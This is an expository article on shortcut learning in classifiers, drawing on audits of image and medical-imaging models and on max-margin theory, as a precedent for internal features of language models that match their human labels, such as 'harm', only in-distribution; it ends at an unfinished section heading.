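# Shortcut learning as a precedent for model concepts that match their human labels only in-distribution

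## What a shortcut is, and what it means for a concept to match its label

An image classifier can pick out the cows in thousands of photographs by detecting the grass under them. When a cow stands on a beach, the same classifier misses it.

A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when an incidental cue, such as grass, stops predicting the label, such as "cow". The intended feature is the property people meant the system to use, here the animal itself. Shortcuts are possible because of spurious correlations, which are statistical links between cue and label that hold in one dataset but may not hold in others.

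A similar problem can arise with large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers look inside these networks for patterns of activity that accompany some property of the text, and they name the patterns. Suppose someone finds a pattern that appears when users make harmful requests, and names it "harm". The pattern might track harm, or it might track words like "bomb" and "kill", which appeared in nearly all the harmful requests studied and almost none of the harmless ones.

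### Training data, test data and data from elsewhere

Developers fit a classifier to one set of labelled examples, the training set, and evaluate it on a separate one, the test set. They usually make both sets by randomly splitting one collection. The test examples are then in-distribution, meaning that they were collected from the same source and in the same way as the training examples. Out-of-distribution examples come from a source that differs systematically from the training source.

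The cow example belongs to the second situation, and the evidence for it is thin. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three photographs through a commercial tagging service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third picture, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". These results show that the service can fail, but three photographs cannot establish that it relied on grass to recognize cows.

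"Recognition in Terra Incognita" gives firmer evidence from camera traps, which stay in one spot and take a picture when an animal passes, so the background hardly changes between pictures. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures taken on even days at ten places in the American Southwest. It got 19% of odd-day pictures from the same places wrong, and 41% of pictures from nine new places. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the error rate still more than doubled at new places, so something besides the surrounding scenery also failed to carry over.

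### Four kinds of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules into four sets, each inside the one before. Its example is a network that must tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are also smaller, are at the top left or bottom right.

The widest set holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as "call it a star if any pixel is white", which fails because the moons are white too. A subset of these rules gets the training pictures right, but some of them overfit, meaning that they fail on new pictures from the same source. A smaller subset also passes an in-distribution test. It contains shortcuts, which fail when the pictures change systematically, and the intended solution, which keeps working.

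A model can pass the in-distribution test for stars and moons by using location, the number of white pixels, or shape. We can tell which rule it uses only by changing the pictures so that the rules give different answers.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same source | Positions shuffled | Sizes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | fails | fails | fails | fails |
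| Memorise the training pictures | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | works | works | fails | works |
| Number of white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Shape | works | works | works | works |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network on such pictures. It passed the ordinary test, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the stars and moons to other positions, because it had learned to classify them by location. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location, so the preference for shape came only from the people who set the task.

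The table also shows that an out-of-distribution test exposes only the shortcuts it breaks. If the researchers had shuffled the sizes but not the positions, the location rule would have kept a perfect score. Geirhos and colleagues add that a good test needs a well-defined intended solution. Harm meets that condition less well than shape does, because people disagree about whether, say, a question on picking locks is harmful. Where they disagree, no test can settle whether a feature matches the word.

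### How an internal feature gets its name

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries at each layer. An internal feature is a direction in the space of such lists, or a single unit, that researchers treat as representing something. Its feature label is the word or phrase they give it.

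One way to name a feature begins with the label. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took 450 prompts from a public test suite, 200 of them unsafe and 250 safe. The safe ones deliberately contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" For each prompt Tsatsos recorded the activations at one layer, averaged them over the last eight tokens, and fitted a linear classifier:

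score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and fitting sets the weights w and the offset b so that unsafe prompts score high and safe ones low. This classifier is called a linear probe, and the direction w is the candidate "harm" feature. Because the probe is trained on its own dataset, it can learn the same kind of shortcut as in the stars and moons example, using activations instead of pixels.

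The other common route begins with no label at all. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder computes a new list z from h, its decoder computes an approximation ĥ from z, and training minimises

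‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of z to zero, so any given text activates only a few. Each entry of z is called a latent.

A person, or more often another language model, then names the latent by reading texts that activate it and writing down what they have in common. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the labelling model gets ten documents that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and ten that do not.

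Probes and latents both give a score, which researchers often evaluate by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random positive example, such as a harmful request, scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC needs no threshold and, unlike accuracy, does not depend on how common the positives are. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a detector that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

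### Agreement under two distributions

Let f(x) be the feature's score on an input x, let t be a threshold, and let L(x) be the human label, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. For inputs from a distribution P, the agreement between feature and label is

A(P) = Pr[ f(x) > t if and only if L(x) = 1 ], with x drawn from P.

A(Q) is the same share under a shifted distribution Q, with f, t and L unchanged. People trained the probe or wrote the label using data from P. Q might contain requests in another style or deliberately difficult cases.

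A(P) is one minus an error rate, so known results about error rates on two distributions apply to it. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) bounds the error on the new distribution using the error on the old one, the distance between the two distributions, and any change in the true labelling. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates this bound. With L fixed, feature and label disagree on some set of inputs D, so A(P) = 1 − P(D) and A(Q) = 1 − Q(D). Agreement can therefore fall by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. High agreement carries over if Q resembles P, but a high A(P) guarantees almost nothing about A(Q) if Q consists mainly of inputs that are rare under P.

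Suppose the cue and the concept disagree on 1% of inputs under P. A feature that tracks only the cue then has 99% agreement, compared with 100% for a feature that tracks the concept. A random test set of 1,000 items contains about ten, give or take three, on which the two features differ, and a test set of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing none. If the annotators also get 1% of the labels wrong, their mistakes produce about as many disagreements as the shortcut does. Switching to AUROC changes little, because a yes-or-no cue that is wrong on 1% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones has an AUROC of 0.99.

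The same feature's accuracy drops to 50% under a distribution Q where the cue and the concept differ half the time, and to zero where they always differ. Researchers often build such a Q by collecting hard negatives, which are examples that have a category's surface cues but don't belong to it, such as the question about killing a Python process.

The same calculation applies to written labels, which are checked on much smaller samples. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count a label as true of a neuron if the neuron fires on all and only the inputs that fit the label. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". A common scoring method checked labels against ten text excerpts, the five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. If a share p of excerpts contains "2001",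 the chance that the random five include one is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p for small p. If p is one in a thousand, the check would miss the error in the label about 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues then sampled phrases that matched each label. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model, they tested 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 by the common method. The neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that matched their labels, and only half of the strings that made them fire matched the labels.

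*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) measured a gap between P and Q for harm. Its probes for separate kinds of harm in a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90% accuracy on test data and 65% on out-of-distribution data.

### Where a mismatch can lie

A drop like that shows that the feature no longer matches its label, but not whether the fault lies in the network, in how people interpret the feature, or in how they use it.

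If the fault is in the network, nothing inside it corresponds to the human concept. A language model might, for example, sort requests only by how dangerous they sound. Its categories may also have no human name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, and allow for units that no ordinary phrase describes. Rewording the label might make it more accurate, but the feature would still not represent harm.

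A fault in the reading means that the network makes the distinction but the probe or the written label misses it. Tsatsos's probes flagged as unsafe 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful in a second benchmark. Either a fault in the network or a fault in the reading could explain this result. To tell them apart, a researcher can train a new probe at the same layer, include hard negatives like these in its training examples, and test it on hard negatives of a different kind. If the new probe succeeds, the fault was probably in the old one. If it fails, the cause is less clear, because the network may represent the distinction at another layer or in a form that no linear classifier can detect. A more flexible probe wouldn't resolve this, because it may compute the distinction itself from other information in the activations.

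Interpreting a latent depends on both the dictionary it comes from and the label written for it, and either can be at fault. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool to separate these faults, and three experts applied it to 16,384 latents from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9b. One latent fired on "station", "static" and "Stanford" but apparently not on "state", which activated a different latent. A label such as "words beginning with sta" would look right on most examples but fail on "state", a very common word. Across the experts' sessions, 45% to 51% of latents were classed as well explained. Another 43% to 46% were classed as having no coherent pattern in the texts that activated them, so no label could have fitted. These shares are rough because each expert judged only about a hundred latents by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest.

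The remaining possibility is a fault in the use: the network holds the right feature and does not act on it. A network represents a property if someone can read it from the activations, and relies on it if changing it changes what the network does. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can carry leftover information that later layers never draw on. Testing for reliance takes an intervention. A researcher can delete the probe's direction from the activations,

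h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

and watch whether the output changes. A change suggests that the network was using what the direction carried, provided the deletion did not damage other information along with it. No change is weaker evidence, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Huang and colleagues intervened by swapping a neuron's activation between two inputs, for example two versions of "The year after Y is" with different years, to see whether the model's answer followed the swap. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels through to the output.

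An image classifier's "cow" label is its output, so people read the same thing the system produces, and if it fails to recognize a cow on a beach, the network's own rule is at fault. With a named feature inside a language model, all three possibilities remain open, and how much each one matters depends on the purpose. A monitor that flags harmful requests needs only a correct reading of the feature, so it can work even if the model doesn't use the feature as expected. But someone who expects the model to refuse because its "harm" feature is active needs the model to use the feature that way.

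## What audits of image classifiers found

Many of the best-documented shortcuts come from medical imaging. Hospitals record how they took each image and how they treated the patient, so researchers can check whether a classifier responds to the disease or to something that accompanies it.

### The hospital as a cue for pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from two institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data.

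Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the X-rays from one training hospital, Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% of those from the other, the NIH. A network could therefore guess the diagnosis by recognizing the hospital. A network trained only to recognize the hospital did so correctly for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones.

In the same study, a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861. AUROC measures how often a patient with pneumonia is ranked above a patient without it, across all such pairs. In about 73% of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other was at the NIH, so the rule ranked them correctly. In another 25%, both patients were at the same hospital, so the rule could only guess, which is right half the time. Together, these give an AUROC of about 0.86.

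The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 overstates how poorly the network did in Indiana. When tested on one training hospital at a time, so that identifying the hospital couldn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, no better than in Indiana. The network had evidently learned something about pneumonia, but the hospital cue had inflated its score on the pooled test set.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether the cue could also make a network worse at detecting pneumonia. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

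| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUROC at the two training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about equally well at those hospitals and in Indiana. As the rates moved apart, its score at the training hospitals rose and its score in Indiana fell. The hospital was just as easy to identify from the X-rays in the balanced set, so this lowered the Indiana score only when the hospital also predicted the label. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

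To see how the network identified the hospital, the researchers used heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

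Similar cues existed within a single hospital. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The researchers later learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

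### Matching patients to expose a cue

Researchers can break the link between cue and label by testing at a second hospital, or by choosing test patients so that the cue no longer predicts the label. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used the second method on a classifier trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system.

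The classifier detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. From the same X-rays, the researchers could also predict all 19 other variables they tried, including the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (0.79). Most of these variables were associated with fracture. A classifier that used only hospital variables, such as the scanner and the department, detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.89.

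The researchers kept the image classifier fixed and changed the test set. For each X-ray with a fracture, they picked one without a fracture, and they made the two patients more and more alike:

- With a random choice, the AUROC was 0.77.
- With patients matched on age and sex, it was 0.76.
- With patients also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls, it was 0.67.
- With patients also matched on scanner, department and other hospital variables, it was 0.52, no better than guessing.

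An auditor who had stopped at age and sex would have found nothing wrong.

The classifier was weak, which may explain part of the result. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarized it in ten numbers, which may have removed the signs of the fracture before the classifier could learn them. They also had only 572 X-rays with fractures to train on.

A stronger hip-fracture classifier, built by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, passed the same kind of test. When Badgeley and colleagues tested it on matched patients, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Gale's team had about twice as many training images and a much higher share of fractures. Their system also cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which removed many possible cues, and kept the cropped image at high resolution. The test was less demanding because the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, but the result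 still shows that a network can learn to detect the fracture itself.

### COVID-19 and the marks on the film

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers got X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined what networks learn from such datasets. They had to recreate the published classifiers because researchers tend to release directions for making a model rather than the trained model, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

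DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined X-rays of infected patients from an online collection, gathered by volunteers and researchers largely from figures in publications, with X-rays of uninfected patients from the NIH. A network trained on it had an AUROC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources and 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts, because both groups of patients came from one region. But a network trained on those data generalized no better, scoring 0.995 on the Spanish X-rays and 0.70 on the first dataset.

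A drop like this can have other causes. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients may have had nothing visible on their X-rays. The researchers therefore counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

Heatmaps then suggested that the network used cues such as the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the images and the position of the patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested some of these by editing X-rays. When they replaced the left-right marker in one uninfected patient's X-ray with one from an infected patient's, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only about four had as large an effect. Two other markers, which the heatmaps had not highlighted, had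 no more effect than random patches, so the network did not use the marker in every image.

The networks had also learned some real signs of disease, since the heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs. Yet even the score of 0.76 in Spain may partly reflect shortcuts. A network can recognize a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray at new hospitals, and infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in both datasets. If cues like these are linked to infection in both places, testing at a second hospital will not expose them.

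### Drains, ink and bandages

Some cues accompany a disease almost everywhere because they come from its treatment. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detected pneumothorax with an overall AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

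Patients with drains made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, so they dominated the overall score. They also needed the network least, because doctors had already found and treated their condition, which can be fatal if untreated.

A radiologist discovered the problem by reviewing the network's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers then tried to find it automatically by grouping the pneumothorax cases by the network's activations. In the group with many errors, 17% of images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. The method can identify a suspicious group, but a person must still look at the images and recognize what they have in common. On a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, the method did not separate the relevant groups.

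The researchers did not edit drains in or out of the X-rays, so other differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. Uneven performance does not always come from a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found that Gale's hip-fracture network, which kept its score on matched patients, detected 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of subtle ones, because subtle fractures are harder to see.

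Doctors may draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that this ink can mislead a melanoma classifier. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, ink beside benign moles led the network to rate several of them as more dangerous, and its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly classified, fell significantly.

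A bandage can lead a classifier to mistake malignant skin lesions for benign ones. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet50, a widely used image network, to tell the two apart. They used a public collection of images in which half of the benign lesions, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, appear with a coloured bandage. The network correctly classified only 33.5% of malignant lesions with bandages, compared with an average of 71.6% across the four combinations of lesion type and bandage presence.

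The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations, found the 1% of latents most correlated with bandages, and set them to zero. This raised accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages to about 75% without retraining the network. The network had therefore already represented useful information about the lesions, even though it relied on the bandages. The same step raised the accuracy of an older network, AlexNet, from 39% to between 53% and 59%.

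### Tags and backgrounds in ordinary photographs

Classifiers trained on everyday photographs also learned shortcuts. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of labelled pictures. Many of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source, and heatmaps showed that the classifier was responding to the tag. It no longer recognized a horse once the tag was removed from the picture, and it labelled a car a horse when the tag was pasted onto the car's picture.

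Backgrounds are harder to remove than a tag, because every photographed object has one. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao et al., 2020) cut objects out of photographs and placed them on backgrounds from other categories. Accuracy fell, although networks that were more accurate overall tended to depend less on the background. The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues showed that cropping out the background does not always solve the problem.

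### Do large pathology models still encode the hospital?

The medical classifiers described so far learned from labels for particular diseases. Developers have since built foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images, usually without diagnostic labels. Other developers then train small classifiers on these models' activations, much as researchers train probes on a language model.

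In pathology, the images show thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories use different stains and scanners, so an image can reveal where it came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 small images covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar activations and computed a robustness index:

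R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all the images. A value below 1 means that the centre shapes the model's activations more than the cancer does. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a linear classifier trained on its activations identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

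A network can represent the centre without using it in the diagnosis, so de Jong and colleagues also examined classification errors. They classified each image by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours and, when this was wrong, checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the image, compared with about 20% expected if the centre had made no difference.

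That result shows that the centre caused errors, but a better classifier might make fewer. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses overall similarity and cannot ignore the part that reflects the centre. A trained linear classifier can give that part little weight if the centre does not predict the diagnosis in its training data. The balanced pneumonia experiment fits this account, since the hospital was easy to recognize but the network still scored about as well on images from Indiana.

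Later work tested more models and more realistic uses. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, describes a study in which Kömen and colleagues compared 20 pathology models. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a version of the index where 1 would mean full robustness, and those trained on more data tended to score higher. Kömen and colleagues also tried standardizing the stain colours and correcting the activations for differences between centres, but even both steps together did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

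*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) introduces another measure of how strongly non-biological differences shape a model's activations. Across 20 models, the measure closely tracked how much the classifiers built on them relied on shortcuts. Encoding the centre therefore does seem to matter for these classifiers, though it need not in every case.

Developers can reduce the problem by training the models further. PathoROB, the benchmark used in several of these studies, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reported that further training raised the robustness index of every model it tested by 0.048 to 0.366. The scores tended to converge at around 0.9,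 and the models lost comparatively little of their ability to group images by biological class.

Large pathology models thus still encode which medical centre a slide came from, and this makes their classifiers less accurate on slides from other centres. The effect varies between models, and developers can reduce it. Because these benchmarks use archived slides, they do not measure how many patients would receive a wrong diagnosis. They also do not establish how far foundation models for X-rays share the problem.

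### How common are shortcuts?

The audits show that a classifier can get a very high test score while relying largely on a shortcut. They don't show how often classifiers learn shortcuts, because researchers usually publish an audit when they have found a failure. To estimate that rate, someone would have to audit a sample of classifiers chosen without knowing how the audits would turn out.

Some networks did generalize, including Gale's hip-fracture network. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports another, which had an AUROC of 0.82 on later X-rays from its own hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. These scores are far below the 0.99 that the COVID-19 networks of DeGrave and colleagues reached on their own data, but they dropped little, if at all, on outside data. This is good evidence that the network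 did not rely on a cue peculiar to one hospital, though it may have relied on cues that all four datasets share.

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between a network's performance at its training hospitals and at an outside one, and found a significant drop in three. The other two used the Indiana dataset, which was so small that they could easily have missed a moderate drop.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) audited datasets instead of classifiers. The researchers trained each network to detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate infected patients from uninfected ones, that property could serve as a shortcut. Of four COVID-19 X-ray datasets, only COVIDx showed these shortcuts. Computer scientists had assembled COVIDx, while medical professionals had curated the other three. Four datasets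 are too few to estimate how common such shortcuts are, and the method finds only the properties that researchers think to test.

The pathology benchmarks come closest to a fair sample, because researchers tested the models that were available rather than selecting ones that had already failed. All ten models in the study by de Jong and colleagues strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. The share of finished classifiers that rely on such a cue could be much lower.

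The count also omits shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Most of the discoveries depended on images from a second hospital, detailed records, or a person who recognized the cue. Records help only if they contain the right variable, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always follow the variables developers have. The radiologist who reviewed the pneumothorax errors could recognize a chest drain, but nobody could have spotted the hospital's signature that way, because it was present in most regions of the X-ray, including many with no token or text.

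## Why training favours shortcuts

The hospital cue misled Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network only when it predicted the label. A shortcut therefore arises only when the training data contain a cue that tracks the label and training leads the network to rely on that cue even though the intended feature is also available.

Classifiers sometimes learn a cue because it adds information. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the example of the ink beside moles. The ink may reflect something the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so even the most accurate possible classifier would use it. This explanation doesn't apply when the intended feature already determines the label, as an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow, yet classifiers learn shortcuts in those cases too.

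### A worked example

Suppose each example consists of two numbers. The intended feature a is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, without exception. The cue c is +3 or −3, and its sign agrees with a throughout training. A linear classifier computes

score = w₁a + w₂c

and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Many choices of weights fit the training data perfectly, including (1, 0), which uses only the intended feature, and (0, 1), which uses only the cue.

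Developers usually choose the weights by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps to reduce a loss. A common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the score multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. If some linear classifier fits the data perfectly, gradient descent gradually turns the weights towards the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*).

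In this example, every training example imposes the same condition, w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy it are

w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3,

with a squared length of 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1. Using the intended feature alone would take weights with a squared length of 1. The cue gets more weight because its values are larger, so a small weight on it goes further.

If the cue flips to −3 on a positive example, the score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model wrongly classifies the example as negative. If the cue flips on every example, accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

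For a cue of size k, the weight is k/(1 + k²) on the cue and 1/(1 + k²) on the other feature. A positive example with the cue flipped then scores (1 − k²)/(1 + k²), which is negative when k is above 1. When k is exactly 1, the two features have equal weight and the score is zero. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) derives the same even split for a regression in which a cue and a known concept always have the same value.

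If the training data also includes one positive example with the cue flipped, the weights must also satisfy w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. Summing the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are now w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and the classifier ignores the cue. A single counterexample among a million examples would have the same effect, because the max-margin solution does not depend on how often each kind of example occurs.

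### Why rare counterexamples help less in practice

Real training sets often contain counterexamples to a shortcut, such as a few cows on beaches when most are on grass, yet classifiers trained on them still use the shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, traced this to slow convergence and to the geometry of real data.

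Early in training, every example affects the weights about equally, so the common examples have the most influence overall. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the cue's contribution to the score, relative to the intended feature's, then shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving this relative contribution requires roughly squaring the training time. It also shrinks more slowly when counterexamples are rarer.

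Suppose one training example in 1,000 is a counterexample, both weights start at zero, and the loss is e⁻ᵐ, which behaves much like the logistic loss. Let t be the number of steps times the step size. The cue's contribution, 3w₂, soon levels off near ½ ln 999, or about 3.5, where the common examples and the counterexamples have equal and opposite effects on w₂. The intended feature's contribution, w₁, grows roughly as ln(0.063t), so it overtakes the cue only at t ≈ 500. Until then, the classifier gets every counterexample wrong. At t = 1,000,000 the cue still contributes 31% as much as the intended feature, so a misleading cue a little over three times its usual strength would reverse the prediction.

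Nagarajan and colleagues also found this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each training image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that opposed it. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the opposing ones ten to one. Duplicates leave the max-margin solution unchanged, but the networks became more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

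The geometric problem arises because real cows differ from one another, and fitting more of them takes larger weights. A classifier can keep its weights small by using the cue for most examples and fitting the few counterexamples separately. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the counterexamples without the cue, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples without it. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, for a class of simple tasks with a cue of +1 or −1, the max-margin solution gives the cue a weight of at least about 1 − 2√r. If r is 0.01, this weight is at least 0.8, and flipping the cue lowers a margin of 1 to −0.6 or less.

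Puli and colleagues showed that a classifier can also fit the exceptions through irrelevant details. In the worked example, give the counterexample a third number that equals 3 for it and zero for every other example. The classifier can now memorize the counterexample by this detail and continue to use the cue:

| Training data | Weight on intended feature | Weight on cue | Weight on detail | Score of a new positive example with the cue flipped |
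|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue always agrees | 0.1 | 0.3 | none | −0.8 |
| One counterexample added | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| One counterexample added, with its own detail | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.29 |

Puli and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 training examples. The intended feature always agreed with the label. The cue was ten times as large and agreed about 90% of the time. Each example also included 298 numbers of random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data by using the noise to fit the hundred or so examples where the cue was wrong, even though it had fewer weights than training examples. On data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

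They also proved that the cue loses its influence in this set-up if every example must have the same margin, because only the intended feature can produce equal margins. Loss functions based on this idea reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks. The shortcut therefore comes partly from the usual loss, as well as from the data.

### Simplicity bias

In the worked example, both features are equally simple, and the cue has larger values. Neural networks also favour features that need a simpler rule, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. One piece is enough if positive examples have high values of the feature and negative examples have low values, but the boundary needs several if the classes alternate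 in bands.

Shah and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Their data contained two features, each sufficient to predict the label. One separated the classes with a single cut, while the other arranged them in three bands. They proved that after a few steps of training, the network classified almost perfectly but had learned almost nothing about the bands. Training favoured the simpler feature even though using both would have given a larger margin.

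In another experiment, each image joined two pictures, either a handwritten zero with a car or a handwritten one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, and shuffling the vehicles among the images had no effect on the networks' predictions. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so it was able to learn to tell cars from trucks.

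In another experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%. So a shortcut can lower accuracy even in-distribution. But all these datasets were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the shortcuts in real data are simple.

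Researchers also cite simplicity bias to explain why neural networks generalize well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that no proof connects an individual model's simplicity to generalization. A simple rule may be the intended one or a shortcut, depending on the task.

### Predictivity and availability

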